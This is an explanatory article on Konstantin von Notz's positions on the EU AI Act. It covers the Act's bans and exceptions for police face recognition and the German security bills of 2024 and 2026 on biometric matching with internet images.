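# Konstantin von Notz on the EU AI Act and the regulation of AI

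## Who Konstantin von Notz is, and how the AI Act works

Konstantin von Notz (born 1971) is a German lawyer and Green politician who has sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, since October 2009. He works on internal security, civil liberties and digital policy. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in German the KI-Verordnung) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It affects all three areas, most directly by limiting how the police may use face recognition.

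### Career and offices

Konstantin von Notz studied law in Heidelberg, wrote a dissertation on Protestant church law and, from 2004, practised law in Mölln, his home town in Schleswig-Holstein, according to the Bundestag's official biography from April 2010, *Dr. Konstantin von Notz, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen*. In his first term he was the Green group's spokesperson on internal affairs and digital policy. He became a deputy chair of the group after the 2013 election and led the Green members of the committee that investigated surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Since 2018 he has belonged to the Parliamentary Oversight Panel (Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium), which supervises the federal intelligence services. In their November 2024 interview, *Wie steht es um die parlamentarische Kontrolle von Nachrichtendiensten?*, Aden and Dingeldey introduce him as the panel's chair for the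 2021–2025 term.

*Für Klima. Für Fortschritt. Für Frauen. Für euch*, the Grüne Bundestagsfraktion's 2025 guide to its members, lists von Notz as a deputy chair, a full member of the interior committee and the oversight panel, and coordinator of a policy area covering internal security, civil rights and digital affairs. Rebecca Lenhard is the group's spokesperson for digital policy, and Marcel Emmerich is its spokesperson for internal affairs. A Green press release on AI is therefore not, by itself, evidence of von Notz's own view.

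The Greens were in opposition when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. They governed with the Social Democrats and the liberal FDP from December 2021 until that coalition broke up in November 2024, stayed on in a minority government until May 2025, and have been in opposition since. During most of the negotiations on the Act, von Notz could therefore press ministers of his own coalition, who cast Germany's vote in Brussels. He never had a vote on the Act himself, because the European Parliament and the Council of national governments decide on EU regulations. Related German laws, such as those on police powers and the choice of supervisory authorities, go to a vote in the Bundestag, where the Greens now lack a majority.

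### Duties by level of risk

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bases duties on how much harm a given use of AI could do. People usually picture this risk-based regulation as a pyramid with four levels, although no article of the Act lists them as such.

- **Prohibited practices.** Article 5 bans a short list of uses outright or with exceptions. One is social scoring, where an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly in an unrelated context.
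- **High-risk systems.** These may go on the market if their makers and users meet a long set of duties. Software that ranks job applicants is an example.
- **Systems with transparency duties.** Under Article 50, the provider of a chatbot must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine.
- **Everything else.** A spam filter carries practically no new duties.

Most of the Act's text concerns high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs an outside safety check. Annex I lists the relevant product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. Article 6(2) covers uses in eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, including employment, education, migration, law enforcement and biometrics. A system in one of these areas can be exempt under Article 6(3) if it does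 only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. The provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage risks, check training data, write technical documentation, keep logs and design the system so that a human can oversee it. The deployer, a professional user such as a police force, has separate duties under Article 26.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fit this scheme badly because they have no single use to classify. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them. The final Act does, and it regulates the models themselves rather than their uses. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, though the requirements are lighter for open-source models. Article 51 presumes that a model poses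 "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The remaining dates come from European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. The two institutions then negotiated a common text with the Commission, in a process called a trilogue, and reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Official Journal published the Act on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

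Live face recognition was one of the points of disagreement. Parliament entered the trilogue seeking a complete ban on real-time biometric surveillance. Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* reports that the December 2023 deal instead let police use the technology in cases such as kidnapping and terrorism. Each country could still adopt stricter limits.

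### The ban on real-time identification, and its exceptions

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, without their taking part, by comparing their faces, voices or gait with a database. Article 5(1)(h) bans the police from doing this in real time in publicly accessible spaces. *Recital 32* of the Act's preamble, published on the European Commission's website, explains that the practice is banned because it can affect a large part of the population, "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from going to demonstrations. It adds that technical errors can lead to discrimination.

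The ban covers use, and only use for law enforcement. Selling the equipment remains legal, and a supermarket that scans faces has to reckon with data protection law instead. The letter then allows three purposes where the use is strictly necessary:

1. the targeted search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing persons;
2. preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
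3. finding or identifying a suspect in one of the crimes in Annex II, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls these exceptions narrow. The first two are fairly narrow, but the third is broader. It covers not only kidnapping and terrorism but all sixteen entries in Annex II, including drug trafficking, organised robbery, environmental crime and sabotage.

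Many of the limits are procedural. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though registration can wait in an emergency. A judge or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance. In urgent cases police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data and results. No decision that harms a person may be based solely on the system's output.

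To use the exceptions, a member state must also pass a national law under Article 5(5) that sets out the purposes, the crimes and the authorisation procedure. Until it does, the ban in that country is complete. National parliaments thus control how much real-time identification is permitted under the Act. In Germany, that control lies largely with the Bundestag and the state parliaments.

Enforcement is a weak point. A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, but Article 99 lets each member state decide whether and how far its public authorities can be fined. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, the German network regulator's guidance on Article 5, says that every case needs its own assessment. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation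 (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) help with that assessment but are not binding.

### Face databases and retrospective searches

Identifying a face requires other images to compare it with. Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping, which means collecting pictures in bulk from the internet or from surveillance cameras. The ban has no exception for the police. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide by a European network of digital rights groups, describes it as covering all scraping of the internet for such databases. That goes further than the text, which covers only systems that create or expand a database, and only if the scraping is untargeted. If an investigator compares one suspect's photograph with pictures on the open web, the wording does not settle whether there is a database or whether the collection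 is untargeted. This matters in practice for German police law.

Retrospective identification is the same matching done later, on stored pictures. The Act treats it as high-risk but does not prohibit it. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) sets out this distinction under the subtitle "Much ado about nothing?". The worry that the ban changes little is understandable, because police who may not scan a square live can record it and search the recording. But the definition of "real-time" in Article 3 includes short delays, so waiting a few minutes does not make a live search retrospective.

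Article 26(10) sets the conditions for true retrospective searches. Police who search for a suspect or a convicted person need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence, which is probably the most common reason to run such a search. The article doesn't limit searches to a list of serious crimes, so a minor theft can be enough under EU law. Untargeted use with no link to an offence, the threat of an offence or a missing person is forbidden, and here too the output alone cannot justify a decision against someone. Article 14(5) also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement where it would be disproportionate.

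These limits are real but much looser than those on live identification, even though a person the software wrongly identifies suffers the same harm in both cases.

### National security, and stricter national rules

These rules do not bind the intelligence services in their intelligence work. Article 2(3) leaves national security to the member states and exempts AI systems whose sole purpose is military, defence or national security. The exemption covers any type of organisation, including a private contractor that works only for an intelligence service. If a police force takes over a system from an intelligence service to investigate crimes, the Act applies to that use because the purpose has changed. The rules on AI for the services von Notz helps to oversee therefore have to come from German law and the German constitution.

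In general, a country may not go far beyond the Act, which is meant to create one market with one set of rules. Its first recital rules out national restrictions on AI systems unless the Act expressly allows them. The Act does allow stricter national laws on remote biometric identification, under Article 5(5) for real-time use and Article 26(10) for retrospective use. EDRi bases its campaign advice on these provisions, arguing that governments can turn the partial police ban into a full one at any time and could extend it to private companies. Germany could make the police ban complete by passing no law to use the exceptions, although an explicit ban would be harder for a later majority to overlook.

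### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In 2026 the EU amended the Act before most of the high-risk rules had begun to apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which Parliament and Council signed on 8 July, explains that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national authorities. It entered into force on 27 July, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026).

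The main change is delay. These are the dates that now apply:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original Article 5 bans, including those on real-time identification and face scraping |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI for sexual images without consent and for child sexual abuse material |
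| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the regulated products of Annex I (originally August 2027) |

The new bans, in Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb), cover "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into realistic nude pictures, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if the system is meant to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A user breaks it only by using the system to produce such material. The Omnibus also softened some duties. Companies must still take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. AI in machinery moves largely to the separate EU law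 on machines.

The amendment left the existing bans on live identification and face scraping unchanged, but it delayed the authorisation rule for retrospective identification in Article 26(10). Article 26 is in the part of the Act that the EU postponed for Annex III uses, which include biometric identification. The rule therefore starts on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Until then, data protection law and national police law have to regulate retrospective identification.

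Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the cut-off date, as long as their design does not change significantly. Recital 39 extends this exemption to new copies of the same model. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

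## What von Notz said about risk categories and bans while the Act was negotiated

No speech, press release or interview has turned up in which von Notz comments on the AI Act itself between the Commission's proposal in April 2021 and the Council's final vote in May 2024. The plenary records and the Green group's press archive may well contain some. For now, the evidence consists of a 2021 party amendment he signed, a coalition agreement he helped negotiate, and a detailed Bundestag motion from January 2020, fifteen months before the Commission's proposal.

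The division of labour among the Greens may explain part of the gap. The Digital Committee led on AI Act motions in the Bundestag, and von Notz was apparently only a deputy member, since the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023) lists him in the second of two columns of Greens. His field was internal security, and both documents he signed are about face recognition.

### The motion of January 2020

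In early 2020 the interior ministry under Horst Seehofer of the conservative CSU was drafting a police law that would have allowed face recognition at busy stations and airports. According to Biometric Update, the plan covered 135 stations and 14 airports. On 24 January Seehofer said he would remove the passage, though a ministry spokesman added that the minister had not changed his mind. A few days later von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues (2020), in the motion *Freiheit und Rechtsstaatlichkeit erhalten*, asked the Bundestag to make the government drop the idea for good. Von Notz is the first signatory, but the motion came from the whole Green group, then in opposition.

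The Greens wanted the government to draft a ban on identifying people in public by their faces or other biometric features "anlasslos", meaning without a specific cause, and to work for the same ban in EU law. They also wanted it to press for a clarification that business models like Clearview AI's break European data protection law. Clearview, a US company, had collected almost three billion pictures of people in a searchable database.

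Their main reason was that democracy needs public places where people can move and speak unobserved. People who feel watched adjust their behaviour, often without noticing, and fewer of them take part in politics. This "chilling effect" harms society as a whole, including people whom no camera identifies. The EU later gave much the same reason in the Act's preamble. Von Notz and colleagues also pointed to social credit systems in undemocratic states, which combine face recognition with citizen ratings.

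One passage in the motion comes close to the idea of risk categories. A Bundestag commission of inquiry on AI was then discussing algorithms with an "unacceptable potential for harm", and the Greens argued that the decision on face recognition would help determine whether Europe could write effective rules for AI at all. This implies that no safeguard can make some uses acceptable, which is the logic behind Article 5. It is unknown how von Notz would have classified less risky uses, such as hiring software or credit scoring.

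### The police case for face recognition

Seehofer considered face recognition a "valuable contribution" to police work. Von Notz and colleagues agreed that stations and airports have special security needs and that video recordings can help to identify and convict offenders afterwards, but they disputed that face recognition makes these places safer. They cited the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, which said that with the error rates found in a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station, the police would have to expect thousands of people to be wrongly recorded each day. Officers would lose time checking false alarms, and people who already face discrimination would suffer more of it.

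The arithmetic behind this objection is sound even for fairly good software. If a system wrongly flags one passer-by in a thousand, the police at a station with 100,000 passers-by a day get a hundred false alarms daily, on most days without a single wanted person in the crowd. But the objection gets weaker as the software improves, and the Südkreuz figures date from 2018. The chilling effect is the argument that can support a permanent ban, because it doesn't depend on errors. If anything, a system that recognises everyone correctly makes the effect worse.

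The motion does not directly address the hardest case, a live search for one abducted child. Its key word, "anlasslos" ("without cause"), can be read in two ways. Such a search has a cause, so perhaps the Greens meant to leave it legal. But the software has to scan every face in the station to find the child, and nearly all of those people have given no cause. The second reading, which would rule the search out, fits the rest of the text better, because the Greens also rejected the planned police powers as a whole. The motion is even less clear about searches of stored recordings. It makes no separate demand on them, although its signatories accepted that recordings help to solve crimes.

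### The Commission's proposal and the "red line" of 2021

According to a leaked paper that von Notz and colleagues cited, the Commission had considered banning face recognition in public for three to five years, for companies as well as authorities. Its April 2021 proposal was milder. It banned live identification by the police, with a list of exceptions. Forty members of the European Parliament had called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance that month. Patrick Breyer's *AI proposal* records that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen defended the exceptions as necessary to look for missing children and criminal suspects. Breyer, a Pirate Party politician who sat with the Greens in the European Parliament, found this unconvincing.

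Greens/EFA, the Greens' group in the European Parliament, replied to the Commission's case by calling the procedural safeguards in the proposal "a mere smokescreen" and warning that the technology would falsely incriminate people. This reply came from the group, not from von Notz.

In a reply published by Rasmus Andresen, a German Green in the European Parliament, von der Leyen offered transparency duties for all emotion recognition systems and high-risk duties for those used in areas such as employment and policing, but not a ban. There is no record from this period of von Notz's views on emotion recognition or predictive policing (the use of software to forecast crimes or offenders).

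In June 2021, when the Greens met to adopt their programme for the federal election, von Notz was again a signatory, this time as one of 24 co-signatories of an amendment on biometric recognition. In *Änderungsantrag zu PB.I-01*, Gehring (2021) proposed adding a few sentences on the subject to the chapter on international cooperation. The amendment describes such systems as a particular threat to human rights defenders, journalists and persecuted minorities under authoritarian rule. It adds that they threaten everyone's privacy and calls their use in public disproportionate. In the reasons for the amendment, Gehring described face recognition as "a red line" for the Greens.

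This is broader than the 2020 motion. It omits the word "anlasslos" and makes no exception for the police or for stored images. But it is also much shorter, only a few lines in a passage on exports of surveillance technology, so some of the omissions may not be deliberate. It is unclear whether the conference adopted the amendment.

### The promise in the coalition agreement

After the September 2021 election, the Greens negotiated a coalition government with the Social Democrats (SPD) and the FDP. Von Notz led the Green side in the working group on internal security and civil rights, opposite Christine Lambrecht of the SPD and Wolfgang Kubicki of the FDP.

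The SPD, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen and FDP declared in the digital technologies section of their *Koalitionsvertrag 2021-2025* (2021) that European law must rule out "biometric recognition in public spaces" and automated scoring of people by the state. Elsewhere in the agreement, they rejected blanket video surveillance and "the use of biometric recording for surveillance purposes", and promised to guarantee a right to anonymity in public and online. EDRi's *New German government calls for European ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021) ranked these commitments as the strongest in Europe up to that time.

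The two promises differ in ways that mattered later. The promise on European law covers both live and retrospective identification, by companies as well as the police. But Germany could not keep it alone, because other governments and the European Parliament had to agree. The rejection of biometric surveillance does not depend on their agreement and applies to German law too. The phrase "for surveillance purposes" weakens it, however, because an interior minister can argue that searching for one suspect is an investigation and not surveillance.

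No account of who drafted either sentence has turned up. The sentence rejecting surveillance fits the subject of von Notz's working group, while the one on European law belongs to digital policy. In August 2024, von Notz appealed to the agreement's "clear rejection of biometric recording for surveillance purposes" in remarks quoted by Biometric Update.

On AI in general, the three parties supported the Act and "a multi-level, risk-based approach". In the same sentence they promised to avoid rules that hinder innovation by imposing duties in advance. These aims conflict, because the Act's high-risk duties apply before a product reaches the market. The agreement therefore commits the Greens to risk categories but barely indicates how strict the Greens, let alone von Notz, wanted them to be.

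### What the government accepted in Brussels

By November 2022 the national governments were close to a common position in the Council. In AlgorithmWatch's *Biometrische Überwachung im öffentlich zugänglichen Raum* (2022), an open letter to the German government, 24 organisations compared the latest draft with the coalition's promise and found four gaps:

- The ban covered only live identification.
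- It applied only to the police and those acting for them, a limit the coalition agreement does not contain.
- Its exceptions took away most of its effect.
- A government could avoid the Act altogether by invoking national security.

They asked the government to send a clear signal to the other member states. All four gaps remain in the final Act, although Parliament won tighter conditions.

At least one of them matched what Germany wanted. Basic Thinking (2023) quotes the government's position that EU law must not rule out retrospective identification, for example when the police examine evidence. The government did want to exclude live identification. Basic Thinking said that allowing retrospective identification breached the coalition agreement, which it read as a ban without exceptions. The charge is fair for the promise on European law, since "biometric recognition in public spaces"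 has no exception for stored images. The government has a defence on the other promise, because examining evidence after a crime is arguably not surveillance.

As a governing party, the Greens shared responsibility for this position. No record has turned up of von Notz objecting to it, publicly or privately, or reacting to Parliament's June 2023 vote for a full ban on live identification.

In the last phase of the trilogue, the member states pushed for more leeway. In a negotiating document that Henning published in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*, they sought to keep emotion recognition, the automatic sorting of people by ethnicity and the biometric analysis of recorded video. The list was a joint one, so it doesn't show which items Germany wanted.

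Parliament still won several bans in the December deal. An overview by the Humanistische Union, a German civil rights association, lists bans on untargeted face databases, sorting people by sensitive traits such as political belief, and emotion recognition at work and in education. Reclaim Your Face, an alliance of campaign groups, objected in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that the Act mainly sets conditions for biometric surveillance and leaves most of it legal.

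Measured against the documents von Notz signed and the coalition's promises, the final text looks like this:

| Practice | Signed by von Notz, 2020 and 2021 | Coalition agreement on EU law, 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition by police | Ban | Ban | Ban with three exceptions |
| Searches of stored images | No separate demand | No exception for them | Legal, as high-risk |
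| Live face recognition by companies | Ban | No exception for them | Not in the police ban |
| Databases like Clearview's | Illegal under data protection law | No specific demand | Ban on untargeted scraping |
| Social scoring by the state | Criticism, no demand | Ban | Ban, if it leads to unjustified harm |
| Predictive policing | Nothing | No specific demand | Ban on predictions about a person based only on profiling or personality traits |
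| Emotion recognition | Nothing | No specific demand | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |

The Act comes closest to the demand on face databases, where it goes about as far as the 2020 motion and adds a specific prohibition to general data protection law. Von Notz and colleagues treated live face recognition as the central issue, but the Act's rules on it fall short of everything he had signed.

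### The complaint of overregulation

Business groups and conservatives attacked the Act from the other side. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), a July motion from the conservative opposition, called for a German negotiating line that was friendlier to innovation. The Bundestag debated it that October. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU called the government's record in the negotiations disappointing, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023). Franziska Brantner, a Green state secretary in the economics ministry, defended the risk-based approach for the government. That approach answers the complaint for most software, which gets hardly any new duties, but not for companies whose products fall into the high-risk group.

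The government partly accommodated the critics when it pushed, together with France and Italy, for lighter rules on foundation models (also called general-purpose models). Henning reports that this push met with opposition. No comment by von Notz on it has turned up.

After the December deal, Bavaria's digital minister Fabian Mehring welcomed the end of the uncertainty but warned that the law could bankrupt companies, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Gesichtserkennung & GPT* (2023). By January 2024 German approval was in doubt, but KI Bundesverband (2024), the association of German AI companies, still did not want the Act to fail. It criticised the text's definition of AI, but feared that a delay past the European elections would leave companies without clear rules for months.

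The FDP also raised objections over civil liberties. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reports that Svenja Hahn, who had followed the law for the liberal group in the European Parliament, opposed the compromise above all because of biometric recognition in public. Von Notz had signed similar demands, but there is no sign that he wanted Germany to reject the Act over them, and the German government eventually approved it. In October 2025, Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues (2025) praised the Act as a pioneering legal framework in *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen*. This is the first clear verdict on the finished law with von Notz's name on it.

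### The open letter of March 2024

On 13 March 2024, the day of the European Parliament's final vote, 17 organisations wrote to the members of the Bundestag to ask for a German ban on all remote biometric identification, live or retrospective. The signatories of the Humanistische Union's *Offener Brief* (2024) included Amnesty International, the Chaos Computer Club, the Catholic charity Caritas and an association of football fans' legal aid groups.

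They based their case on the coalition agreement, in which the governing parties had promised to prevent biometric surveillance. An EU-wide ban had proved out of reach, but the Act expressly lets member states adopt stricter rules, so a national ban was the remaining way to keep that promise. The organisations added that democratic forces must work together, especially in the political climate of the time, to minimise the scope for institutional abuse of power. Their argument is hard for a coalition politician to dismiss, because a national ban did not need other governments' agreement. However, it does not settle whether the police should lose retrospective searches in serious cases, which the coalition's own government had insisted on keeping.

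A week later, Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues (2024) made a similar demand in *Anonymität erhalten*, a motion to the Bundestag from the opposition party Die Linke. No reply by von Notz to the letter or the motion has been found. When the Council adopted the Act on 21 May, Germany had no national ban.

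## Police, intelligence services and German implementation

In August 2024, three months after the Council's vote, the German interior minister, Nancy Faeser of the SPD, proposed letting the police compare photos of suspects with pictures on social media, rather than moving towards a national ban. Von Notz said this raised "profound constitutional questions", Biometric Update reported. In October he asked the Bundestag to pass an amended version.

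### The security package of 2024

After a deadly knife attack in Solingen in late August, the government put together a "security package" of two bills. One dealt mainly with weapons and asylum. The other, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung*, contained two new police powers. The first was retrospective biometric matching with publicly accessible internet data. The second was automated data analysis, in which software searches across otherwise separate police databases.

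The Greens shared responsibility for the bill, which they and the other two governing groups had introduced in their own names. The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 86. Sitzung* (2024) lists von Notz among the bill's rapporteurs, the members who handle a bill in committee. At the hearing on 23 September, the federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the face recognition clauses too vague and warned that they would affect uninvolved people.

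The coalition then rewrote the bill. Von Notz described the main changes in his speech to the Bundestag and in an assessment quoted in heise online's *Security package*:

- Police may use the new powers only for the gravest crimes, such as murder, aggravated robbery or forming a terrorist organisation.
- They may not search for people who pose no threat, such as witnesses and victims.
- Live data such as video streams is off limits.
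- Outside providers must be based in the EU or the Schengen area.
- Only the head of the agency may order a search, and the agency must log it.
- Before the first search, the government must set out in a statutory order how the technology can work within constitutional and European law.

Von Notz called the restriction to the gravest crimes central. He also explained that the statutory order was meant to bar the police from using the tools at all until the ministry had set out precisely how it would protect fundamental rights. The government had to make the order "im Benehmen" with the data protection commissioner, which in German law requires consultation but not consent. According to a statement published by the Green member Khan, the technology could be used only if there were no data protection concerns, which overstates the requirement.

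The Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 195. Sitzung* (2024) records how von Notz justified the package on 18 October. He said it had become more effective but, above all, more compatible with European law and the constitution. It could now "survive in Karlsruhe", the seat of the Federal Constitutional Court. In a jibe at the conservatives, he mocked the recipe of taking a boundless power, garnishing it with a boundless database and mixing "a bit of AI into this sauce". They shouted back, with some reason, that this described a draft by his own government.

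Alexander Throm of the CDU said that the coalition had cut the package back so far that it had practically no effect. In *Persönliche Erklärung*, the Green member Müller-Gemmeke (2024) said she would vote for the terrorism bill "against my personal conviction", calling its new powers highly problematic for civil rights. Von Notz expressed no such reluctance in public, although he complained that parliament had had too little time. The FDP-Fraktion (2024) maintained that the amended law was fully compatible with the AI Act.

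Von Notz voted for the weapons and asylum bill, which passed by 357 votes to 289. The terrorism bill also passed. His individual vote in the final roll call on it is unconfirmed, but he had asked the Bundestag to approve the whole package, and the coalition groups backed the bill at second reading. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, blocked it the same day. The FDP's *Wir lassen weitere Schritte folgen* (2024) blames the states led by the CDU and CSU, which refused their consent. The Greens later said the bill did not go far enough for those states. Another bill in the Bundestag included the amended clause in a form that did not require the Bundesrat's consent, but the coalition broke up in November and the police never got the power.

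### Did the package break with the demand for a ban?

The amended bill excluded live face recognition, so on that point it did not conflict with the motion von Notz signed in 2020. The motion made no separate demand on stored images, so strictly speaking he did not contradict it there either, but its reasoning applies to them as well. Someone who expects the police to identify demonstrators later from photos on the internet has much the same reason to stay at home as someone who expects to pass a live camera. The motion also treated Clearview's business model as illegal, and a search of the open internet needs the same sort of face database, whoever runs it.

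No statement has turned up in which von Notz addresses this tension. He defended the compromise by saying that the Greens had achieved "numerous very relevant" corrections from a poor starting position. That is a reasonable argument for a junior partner in a coalition under pressure after an attack, but it doesn't explain why a party that had called biometric recognition a red line should give the police this tool at all.

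### One photo, four legal tests

Police who have footage of an unknown man robbing a jeweller's may want to identify him by comparing his face with pictures on the open internet. *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), an opinion by the Bundestag's research service, is the most careful treatment of such a search. It covers only the AI Act, so a search that complies with the Act can still violate data protection law or the constitution.

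The search is retrospective because the police compare a stored picture after a delay, so the ban on real-time identification does not apply. The ban would apply if the police searched for the man's face in a live webcam feed.

Experts disagree less than the headlines suggest about whether a face search needs a banned database. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that examines automated decisions, commissioned a technical report on this from Lewandowski of the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences, published in September 2025. Comparing two given pictures needs no database, but finding one face among billions does, because the software must first collect the pictures, turn the faces into numerical templates and index them. Lewandowski counts any structured, searchable collection as a database, even a temporary one.

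The report also examined ways around this. A program that started crawling the web only when the police asked would need months or years, and the web would change in the meantime. Restricting the crawl to a few sites would miss most pictures, and even single platforms hold billions of them. Platforms' programming interfaces give only limited access. Ordinary image search engines find pictures that look alike, not necessarily pictures of the same person. The research service consulted three further experts, who all agreed that a database is necessary in practice, but the service added that investigators with no other lead might accept a slow, incomplete search that no commercial service would offer.

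Besides a database, the ban in Article 5(1)(e) requires untargeted scraping by an AI system. The government can argue that the scraping is targeted because the police search only for a particular suspect, but the suspicion justifies only the search, not the earlier collection of everyone else's faces. If the police fill the database "like a vacuum cleaner", as the Commission puts it, the collection is probably untargeted. A new database for each case, limited to a defined group of people, would be lawful under this article, though the research service doubts that it would be practical.

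The third condition leaves a larger gap. An ordinary crawler can download pictures without any AI, and older algorithms can measure faces. The research service concluded that the ban does not apply if the police build the database with conventional software, so it rejected Lewandowski's broader view that the Act forbids all such projects. The gap may be narrower in practice, because the research service also says that photos only become a face recognition database once the faces in them are processed into biometric data. Modern systems use neural networks for that step, so an agency that wants accurate results will probably use AI to build the database, even if its crawler does not. No EU court has ruled on this yet.

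If the search uses AI but is not banned, it counts as high-risk. The police still do not need authorisation for the individual search, because the robber is unknown and Article 26(10) exempts initial identification. They would need it if they knew his name and wanted to find out where he was hiding. In both cases, they must document the search and may not act against him on the match alone. The high-risk duties apply only from December 2027.

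The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for national security. The EU's Court of Justice reads "national security" narrowly, as protection against threats to the foundations of the state and society. This includes terrorism but not ordinary crime such as robbery. A system that an agency used exclusively against terrorism would be exempt from the whole Act, including its ban on face databases, but using it even once to search for a robber would bring it back under the Act. The research service found that the government's 2025 drafts were too broad for the exemption because they also covered other crimes and the identification of asylum seekers.

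### The second security package

The CDU/CSU and SPD, in government since May 2025, promised in their coalition agreement to allow retrospective matching with internet data, using AI where useful. By June 2025 the interior ministry had drafts that extended the searches to contact persons, victims and witnesses, although von Notz and his negotiating partners had written protection for witnesses and victims into the 2024 bill.

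The cabinet approved three bills on 29 April 2026. According to heise online's *Digital dragnet search*, the government argues that officers already search social networks for suspects by hand, which is tedious, and that software would do it faster. The government says it will not build a permanent image database or tap public webcams. Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig of the SPD said that withholding such tools from the authorities would be negligent, and that humans would still make the decisions.

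Von Notz answered that the tools affected "potentially everyone, including completely blameless citizens". He questioned whether the drafts were constitutional and objected to the plan to let the police have the matching done abroad, which he saw as an attempt to get around European civil rights. He said that using software from Palantir, a US data analysis company, would be "maximally negligent". He also argued that the ministry was using opaque algorithms to cover up its delays in modernising police IT. His objection that the tools affected blameless citizens would also have applied to the 2024 bill, since an internet search scans innocent people's faces whichever crimes it is used to investigate.

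In July the Greens turned their criticism into a motion, *Rechtsstaat stärken, Grundrechte schützen*. In it, von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues (2026) write that internet matching can be an important tool against the most serious crimes in narrowly limited cases. But they say the government should create a legal basis only after the police, the data protection commissioner, researchers and civil society have tested whether a lawful version exists, for example in a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial that the AI Act provides for).

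| | Package as the Bundestag passed it, October 2024 | Government bills, April 2026 | Green motion, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes | The gravest only | Crimes "of considerable importance" | The gravest only |
| Who orders a search | Head of the agency, as von Notz described it | A judge, in criminal proceedings | A judge |
| Outside providers | EU and Schengen area only | Also outside the EU | In-house system if possible, no untrustworthy non-European companies |
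| Check on feasibility | After the law, before first use | No comparable step known | Before any law |
| Matching by the migration office | Allowed | Wider | Abolished |

The main difference from 2024 is the order of steps. Back then, von Notz accepted the power before there was a technical plan, with its use blocked in the meantime. Now the plan has to come first. The motion still defends the 2024 amendments, on the grounds that the governing groups had fixed the government's badly constructed drafts.

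Von Notz and colleagues would allow matching only without a face database of the kind Article 5 bans, a condition that may be impossible to meet. In the same motion they cite the AlgorithmWatch report, according to which pictures cannot be made searchable without a database. If that is right, and if the database counts as banned, their condition rules out matching except in the narrow cases the research service identified, which involve targeted collections or software without AI. They do not say in the motion whether the Greens would accept either.

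The Bundestag's interior committee heard eight experts on the bills on 21 September 2026. Köver (2026) reports in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that almost all of them apart from the police representatives wanted changes, and some wanted the new powers dropped. Martina Link, vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office, praised the open wording because it would let the police use services such as PimEyes, a face search engine. The police would then not have to collect the pictures themselves, which the AI Act forbids. Köver objects that such companies also break the Act. This is the strongest point against the bills, because a ban gives little protection if the state can hire someone else to break it. It is less clear whether the police would themselves violate Article 5, but the article covers the "use" of a system that builds such a database as well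 as its manufacture.

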